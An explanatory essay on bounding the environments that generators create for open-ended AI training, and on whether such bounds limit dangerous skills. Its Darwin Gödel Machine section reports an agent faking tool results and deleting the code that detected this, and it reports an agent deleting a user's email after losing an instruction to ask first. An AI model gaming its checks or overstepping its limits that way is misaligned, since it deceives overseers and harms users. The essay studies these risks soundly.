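# Bounding the space of generated environments to limit what open-ended AI systems can learn

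## What is an environment generator, and what does it mean to bound one?

An environment generator is a program that creates the worlds, tasks and rewards in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system trains. Most machine learning relies on problems that people chose and data that people collected. An environment generator creates the problems itself and can keep adding new ones, usually harder, as the system improves. Researchers call this kind of process open-ended search when it keeps producing new things, in this case tasks and agents that solve them, without a fixed final goal.

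Bounding a generator means restricting which environments it may produce. A developer might allow only board games, for example, or only worlds that share one set of simulated physical laws. Some researchers have suggested bounds as a safety measure, reasoning that an agent is unlikely to acquire a dangerous skill it never practises. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked more broadly whether an open-ended search can be constrained so that its products are safe.

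Generated environments have since moved into commercial AI development. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments of all kinds. In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) took environments for agents that work at a computer's command line and made them harder with each generation. Training on these environments raised two Qwen language models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, by 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points.

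### The generate-and-train loop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it act in an environment that returns a reward, a number that measures success. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition of an environment, which has a set of possible states, a set of actions open to the agent, a transition function (the rule by which an action changes the state), a reward function, and a rule for what the agent observes. The agent's policy assigns probabilities to its next action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. When the agent is a language model, its actions are mostly pieces of text, some of which call tools such as a search engine.

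Ordinarily a person writes the environment. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, formalised the alternative. The developer supplies an unfinished environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and the generator fills them in. If Θ is the set of possible parameter values and Π the set of possible policies, the generator is a function

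Λ : Π → Δ(Θᵀ)

which takes the agent's current policy and returns a probability distribution over parameter settings. (The superscript T is the number of time steps, since the parameters may change while the agent acts.) The generator proposes environments to suit the current policy, the agent trains in them, and the improved policy goes back into Λ to produce the next batch. The loop runs until the agent stops improving or the computing budget runs out.

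How the generator chooses environments matters a great deal. Walls placed at random rarely form a maze, and a generator that only minimises the agent's reward will wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues therefore trained a second agent alongside the first and rewarded the generator according to how much the second outscored the first. The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail, and gets the most for mazes that are hard but solvable.

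In *SPADE*, Liu and colleagues run the same loop with a single language model in both roles. The model writes each environment as a Python program with two functions. One sets up the world and returns the first observation. The other takes an action and returns the result, the reward and whether the episode has ended. In the smallest example, a word game, the program picks a hidden five-letter word, marks the letters of each guess, gives a reward of 1 for the right word and stops after six tries. The model also writes a hint for every environment, then plays it with and without the hint. Its reward as a generator rises with the difference the hint makes, and rises further when the model wins between 40% and 60% of its games without the hint. Both rules favour tasks at the limit of the model's current ability.

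### A small example: POET's obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system simple enough to explain in full. The agent is a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional simulation. It earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting its body and for motor effort, and loses 100 points if it falls. The environment is an obstacle course, which POET stores as a short list of numbers: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground.

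POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. From then on it keeps a list of courses, each with its own agent, and does three jobs over and over:

- It makes new courses. Any course on which the paired agent scores at least 200 can become a parent. POET copies the parent and changes some of its numbers a little, widening the gaps by 0.4 units, say. It throws the copy away if the parent's agent scores below 50 on it (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and gives priority to courses unlike those it has already kept.
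- It trains every agent on its own course. An agent has solved a course when it reaches the far end with a score of 230 or more.
- It tries agents out on one another's courses. If a visitor beats the resident agent, POET puts a copy of the visitor in the resident's place.

The third job produced the best-known episode in *POET* (Wang, Stanley and Clune, 2019). The first agent had learned to shuffle across flat ground with bent knees, scoring 298. POET then made a copy of that course with stumps added. Shuffling led to stumbles there, and the agent on that course learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved this upright walker back to the flat course. By iteration 2,300 it scored 349 there, while the shuffling agent reached only 309 after training for as long without any transfers.

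The stump course was a stepping stone, an intermediate task or solution that makes a later, better one reachable. Stepping stones often don't resemble what they lead to, and here a harder course led to a better solution on an easier one. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) gives the parallel of the microwave oven, which came from work on radar rather than from attempts to heat food faster. This unpredictability is the main argument for letting software invent the curriculum. It also makes bounds harder to write, because the person who decides which tasks to forbid cannot list in advance all the tasks that lead to them.

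### AI-generating algorithms and Darwin Completeness

POET was a first step in a larger plan. Clune, one of its designers, contrasts two routes to general AI, meaning AI roughly as capable as people or more so. On the manual route, researchers invent the components of intelligence one by one and then work out how to combine them. The other route is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which learns as much of this as possible by itself. An AI-GA has three parts, which Clune calls pillars: automatic search for the structure of the neural network, automatic learning of the learning algorithm, and automatic generation of effective training environments. Clune considers environment generation the least studied of the three and probably the hardest.

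A fixed world limits what an agent can learn. An agent that plays Go against itself faces stronger and stronger opponents, but the board and rules stay the same, so it won't learn to drive or write poetry however long it plays. For it to learn more than Go, its world has to change too.

The range of environments a generator can produce depends on its environment encoding, the format in which it describes an environment. POET encodes each course as a list of numbers. Gaps can be at most 10 units wide and stumps at most 5 units tall, and Clune points out that no setting of the numbers can produce a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. Clune calls an encoding Darwin Complete if it can express any possible learning environment. The name echoes "Turing complete", the term for a system that can carry out any computation.

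Generators that write program code come close to Darwin Completeness. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), language models write both the environment and its reward as code. The system falls short mainly because the code has to run in one particular simulator; a version free to write or install other simulators could in principle create any computable environment. *SPADE* has no such simulator, and Liu and colleagues make the corresponding claim for it. However, a generator may be able to express environments that it is unlikely to write. In *SPADE*, the model writes games or tool-use tasks because the prompts ask for them.

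### What "open-ended" means

POET's designers used "open-ended" loosely, for a process that might keep producing new things forever. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise definition, in which a system is open-ended for an observer if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer.

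Suppose the system produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. In POET's case each artifact would be a course with its agent. The observer has seen everything up to time t and uses it to predict a later artifact, the one at time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and 𝔼 for its average over chance. The system is novel if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : 𝔼[ℓ(t, T′)] > 𝔼[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: however much the observer has seen, and whichever future artifact one picks, a still less predictable one comes later. The system is learnable if

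∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : 𝔼[ℓ(t′, T)] < 𝔼[ℓ(t, T)]

That is, a longer history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

Novelty and learnability are both necessary. A television showing random static is learnable for a while, but it stops being novel once the observer has worked out the statistics of the static. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, each channel is a surprise, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next, so the sequence is not learnable. POET meets both conditions for a time because mutation produces new courses, and each mutation is small enough that a course's ancestors help predict it. Hughes and colleagues expect POET's novelty to level off once its agents can solve every terrain the encoding allows.

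The novelty condition matters for safety. If the observers are the system's own developers, their forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, so they cannot vet its later products in advance. That is one reason to restrict what goes into the process.

### Bounds, and the two conditions

Let U be the set of all possible environments, the ones a Darwin Complete encoding could express. A bound is a subset B ⊂ U, and the generator may draw only from B. Anyone who fixes the free parameters of an environment sets a bound, whether or not safety is the reason. A bounded space can still be large. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a space of simulated three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games, and Hughes and colleagues say its successor has 25 billion task variants.

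Developers can draw the line in four kinds of place.

A domain bound fixes the subject matter. For example, SPIRAL trains language models by having them play language games against themselves. The opponents get stronger, but the rules of the games never change (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026).

A physics bound fixes the transition function in the formal definition, the laws that determine how one state of the world follows from another. For example, all of POET's courses run in the same two-dimensional walking simulator.

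A tool bound fixes which outside software the agent can call. The same survey describes Self-Challenging agents, which write their own tasks and a program to check each answer, but only for tools that someone else has defined.

A bound on the task grammar fixes the elements and rules the generator uses to assemble tasks. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses only written rules, not people or language models, to generate fictional worlds for search agents. Its three training environments differ in the form of their questions: some follow a chain of linked facts, some compare such chains by an attribute, and some filter the chains by an attribute.

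Real systems usually combine several of these. POET fixes the domain (walking) and the physics, and its five obstacle parameters amount to a very small grammar.

What does a bound guarantee? Let G be the set of environments the generator actually produces during training. G is normally a small part of B, because, as *PACE* (2026) notes, the space of possible settings is usually too large to train on in full. Let X be the set of tasks that the developers want to exclude, all of which lie outside B. X need not be everything outside B. If a POET walker turned out to be able to climb a ladder, nobody would mind. A bound that works as intended guarantees

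G ⊆ B, and therefore G ∩ X = ∅

so the agent never trains on an excluded task. Now let R be the set of reachable tasks, meaning all the tasks the agent can do after training, inside the bound or outside it. Safety requires

R ∩ X = ∅

so that no excluded task is among the reachable ones.

Developers can in principle establish the condition on G by inspecting the generator's code. The condition on R depends on how the agent learns and on what it could do before it entered the generated environments. Those earlier abilities matter a great deal for a pretrained model, which has already learned from large amounts of data. The condition on R also depends on how reliably an agent must succeed at a task to count as able to do it, so an agent that manages a dangerous task one time in fifty may or may not count.

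Transfer, the use of a skill in a setting other than the one where the agent learned it, can bring a task into R that was never in G. When Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on generated games, its score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, rose from 70.4% to 75.8%, although the games were seeded with passages from mathematics and science texts. Composition, which combines learned skills to do a task that none of them can do alone, can have the same effect even when each skill is harmless. For example, an agent that learned to find records in one permitted environment and to edit files in another may be able to falsify a record.

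## Who has proposed bounds, and for what purpose?

Some people bound an environment generator to save computation or make its results useful, and others do it to keep an agent from learning dangerous skills. Developers who want useful results hope that skills learned inside the bound will transfer outside it, but those who rely on the bound for safety need at least the dangerous skills not to transfer.

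### A physics simulator, mostly for convenience

In 2019, Clune suggested keeping generated environments inside a physics simulator based on our own laws of physics. He was discussing Generative Teaching Networks, neural networks that produce training data or whole environments for another network. Such a generator can in theory express any environment, and Clune worried that this might leave too large a space to search. The physics bound would narrow the search considerably and make the agent's skills more likely to be relevant to our world and easier for us to understand.

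His own experiments illustrate the point about understanding. A Generative Teaching Network learned to produce images that taught a second network to recognise handwritten digits. The images looked nothing like digits to a person, yet the second network learned from them four times faster than from real digits.

None of these reasons concerns safety, and one of them, relevance, arguably counts against it. An agent that practises under real physics is more likely to learn skills that work in the real world, including harmful ones. Clune expects that a general AI raised entirely in simulation would learn fast enough to cope with our world, for example in a robot's body, without special transfer techniques. If he is right, the simulator would stop confining the agent at about the time that doing so became important.

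Clune discusses safety in a separate part of the essay. He considers the AI-GA route more dangerous than the manual one because someone might put together the right ingredients and set off rapid progress without realising it until afterwards. He also thinks the resulting AI would be less likely to share our values and probably harder to understand. He recommends more research on the safety of AI-GAs and constant contact between their builders and safety researchers. He doesn't propose restricting the generator. He comes closest when he remarks, in another context, that an open-ended algorithm devoted to endless musical innovation would never produce general AI. That amounts to a claim about a domain bound, but he gives no argument for it.

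He does warn against worlds that copy the competition found in natural evolution. An AI in such a world might develop human vices such as violence and deception, because those traits would help it survive. Some researchers might not notice that the incentives favoured those traits, and others might notice but carry on if they thought competition was the fastest route.

### Which worlds reward large-scale goals?

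Richard Ngo, who writes on AI safety, turned a similar worry into a ranking in 2020, in a post belonging to the sequence *Shaping safer goals*. It puts four ways of training an AI in order, from the safest to the most dangerous:

1. Train a language model to answer questions.
2. Train an agent by reinforcement learning on limited tasks, such as games.
3. Train an agent on general tasks in large simulations, over long periods.
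4. Train agents in competition with one another.

Ngo thinks the order also runs from the hardest way of reaching general AI to the easiest. The step from the second to the third matters most for bounds. An agent that only plays games probably ends up with limited goals. In a large, long-running simulation, training rewards the agent for developing large-scale goals, and competition can also lead it to deceive, manipulate and act aggressively. So a bound might affect what an agent pursues as well as what it can do, but a list of excluded tasks addresses only its abilities.

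The post then proposes that developers start training in the dangerous settings, where progress comes easily, and move the agent to safer ones as it becomes more capable. This relies on guesses that the safer settings are hard mainly at the start, so an already capable agent would keep improving in them, and that the agent would not carry over dangerous traits from its earlier training. Ngo was very unsure about the second guess, and suggested finding and removing the parts of the network responsible for pursuing goals before training continued. A bound imposed on a pretrained model has the same weakness, since dangerous traits could carry over from pretraining. Ngo also noted that developers were doing the opposite in practice, starting language models on limited tasks and moving them to larger ones.

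A reader's reply to the post questioned whether even the first setting is safe. A system that can write a good advertising slogan needs some model of human psychology and business. Restricting an AI to answering questions limits the form of its output, but answering them can still require almost any knowledge.

Designers can also add features to an environment to encourage safe behavior. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes training an agent in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), much as evolution made people generally cooperative. OpenAI's hide-and-seek game is an existing example that designers could modify to reward agents for following human instructions. In addition to shaping the environment, people would inspect the trained model for deception and test it on adversarial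 cases.

### Can a designer control what the search produces?

Designers who try to get good behaviour by choosing the right environments influence that behaviour only indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, which normally includes not causing harm. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue.

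They illustrate the levels by treating biological evolution as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence, which would be the ideal objective. The explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, with no direct reward for intelligence or benefit. The agent incentives are drives such as hunger and sexual desire, which helped our ancestors survive and reproduce but now often don't. For example, people use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

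In ordinary machine learning, the first two levels, what the designer wants and what the designer rewards, are similar. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often a guess about which pressures will eventually lead to something good. A bound on environments changes the conditions in which those pressures operate, so it affects the agent's own incentives only indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy.

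They see reasons to doubt that such a regulator can get safe results, because small changes in the starting conditions of a complex system can have large and unforeseeable effects. But they also think there may be regularities that a designer could use. Their examples from biology support both views. Breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations, but people who released cane toads in Australia to deal with one problem did great ecological damage without solving it.

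In the paper, Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate how control can slow progress by comparing two societies that are each trying to develop a single technology. In the first, scientists study whatever interests them and share every finding. In the second, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they tell each other. The second seems likely to progress much more slowly, but the first may discover biological or nuclear weapons along the way and publish them. Ecoffet and colleagues don't say which is better, or where between the two a designer should aim. A bounded generator resembles the second society in limiting subject matter, but it doesn't restrict sharing.

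They also question whether agents should keep strictly to their explicit incentives, because much of what people value, including love, justice and creativity, came from humans going beyond the demand to reproduce. That is a fair point about humans, but it doesn't show that an artificial agent would depart from its incentives in ways people would welcome.

The paper ends with "few confident recommendations", since the subject was little studied and much of the evidence was inconclusive. It proposes experiments instead. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, split it into several copies with different random seeds, and see how far the copies diverge. If they diverged widely under the same bound, a developer could predict little about the outcome from the bound. Another experiment would vary the incentives and the worlds to look for settings that reliably steer the results. The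 paper also outlines a benchmark for finding wanted solutions without ever finding unwanted ones.

### Constraints meant for safety

More specific proposals had appeared by 2026. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, and it includes constraints among the directions for that research. Three of these come close to bounds on a generator.

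In constrained exploration, the developer picks a distance ε and allows only behaviours within that distance of behaviour already known to be safe. A formal specification might define the safe region in simple domains. In domains that involve language, another model would have to judge how new and how risky each output is, so the bound would be only as reliable as that model's judgments.

A complexity budget limits how much one product may differ from the last, so that human reviewers can keep up. This slows the search more than it limits where the search can end up. If each step may change the product by at most δ, n steps may change it by as much as nδ. POET, for example, can widen a gap by 0.4 units at a time, so 25 steps can lead from ground with no gap to the widest gap its encoding allows. A developer who wants to exclude something permanently also needs a fixed limit.

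A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, restricts what the system can affect while it runs. It can prevent an agent from doing damage during training, but it doesn't restrict what the agent learns there.

Sheth and colleagues also suggest rules that the system must never break, and they report an incident that shows how such a rule can fail. A user of OpenClaw, an AI agent program, had told the agent to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the history and lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's email. A restriction in a generator's code would not disappear in that way, provided the agent can't edit the code.

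Sheth and colleagues consider the objections that open-ended systems can't be constrained and that constraints strict enough to work would destroy the benefits. They answer that they want developers to analyse the risks early, rather than to constrain open-ended development broadly. They say early analysis could preserve the benefits and make hasty overregulation less likely. This is a reasonable defence of doing the research, but it doesn't answer the first objection, because it gives no reason to think that a constraint would work. They also say that their proposals are not complete solutions, and that guidance which suits a system early on may stop working as the agent and its environment change.

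They also say that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They present this as a structural fact about open-ended systems, but support it with argument and examples, not measurements. They would allow freer exploration in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery.

### Coding tasks as a safety measure

Papers on two working systems list a domain bound among the safeguards. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The agent is a fixed, pretrained language model plus the code that gives the model tools and instructions. At each step, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent studies its own failures, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still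 edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, which asks for changes to real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent.

In Zhang and colleagues' system, the open-ended part is the growing collection of agents. The tasks come from fixed benchmarks, so the bound is much tighter than any on a generator that invents its own tasks. Zhang and colleagues list the restriction to coding benchmarks as a safeguard, along with sandboxes, time limits, monitoring and a record of every change.

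The restriction limits which tasks affect an agent's score and allows the agent to modify only its own Python code. The language model's weights and the procedure that selects agents from the archive do not change.

Restricting the tasks to coding doesn't limit what the language model already knows, which goes far beyond programming. Coding is also a broad domain, since Python can express any computation and the agent can run commands on the sandboxed machine. Zhang and colleagues chose coding partly because an agent that rewrites itself is doing a coding task, so better scores should mean better self-improvement. The permitted domain therefore includes self-modification, the ability many people would most want to limit.

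The improvements also carried over to other coding tasks and to a newer language model. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. When the researchers switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the original code solved 19.0%. These tests did not measure skills outside programming.

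In a side experiment, an agent got round a restriction while staying inside the domain. The language model sometimes wrote out an invented command and result instead of using a tool. The researchers had the system search for better ways to prevent this, and detected the fabrications using special markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it used a real tool. One agent reached a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, although it had been told not to change the markers. The researchers had hidden the checking functions, and this kind of cheating happened more often when these functions were visible.

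Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents they produced. But they also used sandboxes, time limits and monitoring, so it is unclear from this result how much the restriction to coding contributed.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the agent more evidence to work from by letting it compare its attempts at different tasks, or study how an agent from another line of descent handled a task that the first agent failed. With a Qwen model, the system's score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The evolved code also improved results on benchmarks not used to evolve it, including a rise from 41.7% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The experiments ran in isolated containers with no network access and no permission to write to the host's files.

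The ethics statement in *Mendel Gödel Machine* notes that the agents are not equipped to act outside software engineering, and calls for a new safety review before anyone gives them wider access. It also warns that, without isolation, the same improvements could help people write malicious software or attack vulnerable systems. Those are coding tasks, so restricting the agents to software engineering does not rule them out, and in these experiments the container does more to prevent that harm.

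### Bounds as defects to remove

Many of the same researchers see bounds as a hindrance. Clune calls POET's restriction to obstacle courses a drawback, and suggests giving a generator access to the internet so it could make tasks from videos, textbooks and existing benchmarks. His goal of a Darwin Complete encoding also motivated OMNI-EPIC, which he helped create. Yet he also co-authored the paper by Ecoffet and colleagues, and is a senior author of *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

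The future work planned in that last paper would remove most of the limits on the system. Zhang and colleagues want agents to rewrite the training script, and so update the language model, and to improve in domains other than coding. They suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, which would turn fixed benchmarks into something like an environment generator. They would also like agents to modify the process that selects which of them reproduce.

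They give reasons for keeping some of these restrictions for now, largely the cost of computing. Training a language model takes a great deal of computation, and so would searching over selection procedures. Cheaper computing would remove those reasons and would also weaken Clune's first reason for a physics simulator. Developers who still wanted the restrictions would then need to justify them on safety grounds.

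## How is a bound built in, and what does it still allow?

A designer can put a bound in the format that describes an environment, in the simulator that runs it, in the agent's set of actions, or in the instructions to a language model. Some of these bounds are firmer than others. The generator cannot produce a forbidden environment if the format is too narrow to describe it, but a designer who uses a wider format often has to instruct the generator not to produce one.

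### A list of numbers

POET has the narrowest encoding. Wang and colleagues fix the two-dimensional simulator, the walker's body (four motorised joints and ten distance sensors), the reward formula and the set of five obstacle parameters. The generator chooses only the values of those parameters. Stump height, gap width and step height are each given as a range, from which the simulator draws the size of each obstacle. A stored random seed lets the simulator rebuild exactly the same course later.

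POET's bound is in the code that mutates a course. Every parameter has a maximum, such as nine steps in a staircase, and no mutation can exceed it. A short table lists the maxima, so anyone can see what POET will never generate.

Researchers can tighten the bound further by switching off types of obstacle. In one set of experiments, Wang and colleagues allowed only one type at a time, and POET still produced and solved very hard courses. They picked three of these courses and trained new agents on each from scratch. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, well below the 230 needed to solve a course.

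Even this encoding allows about 390 million combinations of obstacle settings, before counting roughness and the random seed. Stumps, gaps and step heights have 351 possible ranges each if the ends of each range move in POET's fixed steps, and a staircase can have one to nine steps. But all of these environments involve walking over uneven ground, so the number of environments inside a bound is a poor guide to how varied they are.

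### A grammar of goals

XLand, DeepMind's space of simulated 3D games, has a wider encoding. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, the designers fix the physics, the controls, a small set of floor tiles, and the movable objects, which come in three colours and four shapes. Each player also has one of two gadgets. The first freezes an object for five seconds, and the second removes an object or another player for three seconds.

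The generator sets the layout of the world, where everything starts, who else is playing, and what each player has to do. POET's generator cannot change the reward, but XLand's creates a new one for every game.

It builds these rewards from predicates, short statements about the world that are either true or false at any moment. A predicate links players, objects or floors by one of four relations (near, on, seeing, holding) or by the negation of one. The generator joins predicates with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or" to make a goal. If each φ is a predicate, a goal might look like this:

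g = (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (φ₂ ∧ φ₃ ∧ φ₄)

A goal could tell a player to hold a purple sphere close to a yellow sphere, or to stay close to the yellow sphere while watching an opponent who doesn't have it. The player gets a reward of 1 for each time step in which the goal is true and 0 otherwise.

The vocabulary enforces the bound. No goal can refer to a password or a virus, because the grammar has no words for them. But some things a designer might want to exclude, such as competition, depend on how the players' goals relate to each other. Hide-and-seek needs only one predicate, because the seeker's goal is to see the hider and the hider's goal is the negation of that. A designer who shared Clune's worry about competitive worlds could not remove them by deleting a word, and would have to compare the players' goals in each game.

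DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team widened the encoding in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). In XLand 2.0, a game can also contain production rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in the condition disappear and the listed ones appear. These rules change the transition function, so the grammar generates some of the world's laws as well as its goals. The game can hide rules from the player, who must then discover them by experiment.

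The team compares some of the tasks to a toy version of experimental chemistry. The player has to find out which objects combine usefully, avoid dead ends that use up the ingredients, and then improve the procedure. The agent practises a way of working that chemists use, even though the grammar contains no chemistry. The grammar alone does not show whether this practice transfers outside the game.

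### Counting the tasks in a small grammar

A few words can be combined into an enormous number of goals. A cut-down version of XLand's grammar might have one player, the twelve kinds of object (three colours times four shapes), and three relations (the player can hold, be near or see an object). That gives 12 × 3 = 36 facts, and a goal can require each one to be true or false.

If an option consists of three different facts, the generator can choose them from the 36 in 7,140 ways. It also sets whether each fact should be true or false, which multiplies the count by 2³ = 8. The number of goals then depends on how many options the designer allows.

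| What a goal may contain | Number of possible goals |
|---|---|
| One fact, true or false | 72 |
| One option of three facts | 57,120 |
| Two different options | about 1.6 billion |
| Three different options | about 31 trillion |

Some of these goals are redundant, since a player who holds a cube is also near it, and others are impossible. But allowing a third option still multiplies the total by about 19,000 without adding any words to the vocabulary.

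The number of possible production rules grows just as fast. Suppose a rule fires when two objects are near each other and replaces them with none, one or two new ones. Twelve kinds of object make 78 possible pairs, and there are 91 possible results, which gives 7,098 possible rules. There are about 60 billion ways to choose three different rules for a game, not counting the choice of goal or world.

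The real XLand has about 200 predicates. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* puts the number of different two-player games at more than 10³⁷, although the range given by its own theorem works out to about 2 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10³⁶. Each game can be played in any of more than 10¹⁶ layouts if the world is nine tiles by nine.

The small grammar exceeds the 25 billion task variants that Hughes and colleagues give for XLand 2.0 with its third option, and also with three production rules. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* gives a far higher figure for XLand 2.0, over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The two figures probably count different things. The XLand 2.0 team sampled a large pool of tasks before training instead of creating them during training, and 25 billion would be a plausible size for that pool. If so, the pool held at most one in every 4 × 10²⁹ of the tasks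 that the grammar allows.

Sampling in advance helps safety because a developer can inspect the pool before any agent trains on it. Software would have to do nearly all the inspecting, since a person checking one task per second would need almost 800 years to get through 25 billion.

### Code for one simulator

A generator that writes program code no longer has a list of parameters or a fixed vocabulary. *OMNI-EPIC* describes such a generator, which uses language models at several points in a loop:

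1. A language model reads descriptions and code of up to five tasks that agents have learned and five that they have failed to learn, all similar to one another. It proposes a new task in plain English.
2. A language model turns the description into a Python program. The program sets up the world, updates it after each action, calculates the reward, decides when the episode ends and checks for success. If the program crashes, the model sees the error and tries again, up to five times.
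3. Another model compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. An agent trains on the task for two million time steps, starting from the agent that learned the most similar earlier task.
5. The program's own success check decides whether the agent has learned the task. If not, a language model revises the environment, perhaps by making it easier, and training starts again. The task then enters the archive as a success or a failure, and the loop returns to the first step.

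In one short run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at six. In a longer run without training, the generator soon added moving platforms, buttons and levers, although none of its three starting tasks contained moving objects. It also produced a search-and-rescue mission and a game of robot soccer.

The bound comes from the simulator, the robot, and the prompts. All environments run in PyBullet, a physics simulator. The agent controls a robot modelled on R2D2, which has six possible actions: do nothing, go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right, or jump. In the prompts, the researchers tell the model that the robot can push objects but cannot pick up or carry them. They also forbid mazes, ask for designs that do not harm people, and tell the model not to change the lines of code that load other software.

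The robot's six actions are a firm limit, because no environment can add a hand to the robot. The prompts are a weaker limit, because an instruction makes a forbidden environment less likely but not impossible. A Python program can also load other software without changing the lines at the top.

One published task shows how unreliable a description can be. It asks the robot to clean up a construction site by picking up bricks, metal and planks and putting them in bins. The prompts forbid this kind of task, although it is unclear whether the researchers used the same prompts in that run. In the code, however, a brick counts as "picked up" as soon as the robot touches it, and as "placed" when the brick touches the right bin, so the agent practises pushing instead. Here the code is tamer than the description, but the mismatch could also go the other way, so checking a bound requires reading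 the code as well as the description.

The designers want later versions to write any code, not only code for PyBullet. That would remove the firmest limit on the worlds and, unless the designers replace it, leave mainly the prompts to limit them.

### Language-model generators in 2026

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) sets two language-model designers against each other. One writes environments and the other writes policies, both in Python. The environment designer searches for environments where the current mixture of policies does badly, and the policy designer then tries to solve them.

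The system works in three domains. In MiniGrid's mazes, an agent can turn, move forward, pick up or drop an object, and open or unlock a door. In a two-dimensional navigation game, it can move in any direction. In CARLA, a driving simulator, it can steer, accelerate and brake. For each domain, the model must return a single Python class (a template for a program object) with a fixed name and fixed methods, so the rest of the system can use it.

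Sygkounas and colleagues also provide functions that check whether a maze has a solution, and the code prevents the system from using any maze that fails. These checks test whether an environment is usable, while the limits on its content are mostly in the prompts. For example, the prompt for the navigation game prohibits keys, doors and puzzles, but encourages any new difficulty as long as the agent still has to reach a goal zone.

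In the driving domain, the language model may make only one structural change per round. This limit resembles the complexity budget that Sheth and colleagues propose, and it has the same weakness, since small changes add up. The roads began empty and ended crowded with drivers who braked suddenly or ran red lights. In one case, the model placed a red car that looked parked beside the agent's vehicle to confuse it. All of this is still urban driving, but the designer of a "driving only" bound might not have expected the agent to practise against deliberate deception.

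*SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026) generates much richer worlds. Its coding agent, SimCoder, builds streets, mazes and city districts in Unreal Engine 5, a widely used video game engine. SimCoder starts with a fixed set of tools for placing objects, managing the scene and evaluating the result. It can also run arbitrary Unreal Engine commands through what the developers call a Python escape hatch. When a piece of code proves useful more than once, SimCoder can save it as a new tool that works exactly like the original ones.

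A tool bound of this kind sets only the tools the generator starts with, because the generator writes new tools that are added to the permitted list during use. The original tools greatly improve quality (in one comparison, scenes scored 0.45 with them and 0.16 without), but they don't limit what SimCoder can build.

The tasks in *SIMWORLD STUDIO* are much narrower than its worlds. In the experiments, an agent has to reach either a set of coordinates or a named object, and the system measures success by the agent's distance from the target. XLand instead has simple worlds and a huge variety of goals. For a developer worried about what an agent might learn to do, *SIMWORLD STUDIO* has the more useful bound, because the task is only to reach a target, such as a bench, however realistic the city is. However, a richer world gives an agent more to discover by accident.

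These systems are part of a much larger group. Li and colleagues sort environments for language-model agents into eight domains, among them computer interfaces, coding, games, and research on the web. They also sort the generators that work with code or explicit rules by how much freedom they have:

- Some turn existing problems into environments. SWE-Gym, for example, uses reported bugs and proposed changes from 11 Python projects. The source material limits the subject matter.
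- Some build simplified copies of real systems. VeriEnv clones websites, so its limits depend on which sites the developers choose.
- Some invent environments from few examples or none. One such generator, gg-bench, invents new two-player games, and another, AutoEnv, creates worlds across many domains.

The survey also covers neural networks that act as environments by predicting what the agent will see after each action, as pixels, text or internal codes. These networks have no written rules that a developer could read to find what is ruled out, and Li and colleagues note that their correctness is hard to test by running code. A developer can still restrict the training data or filter the output.

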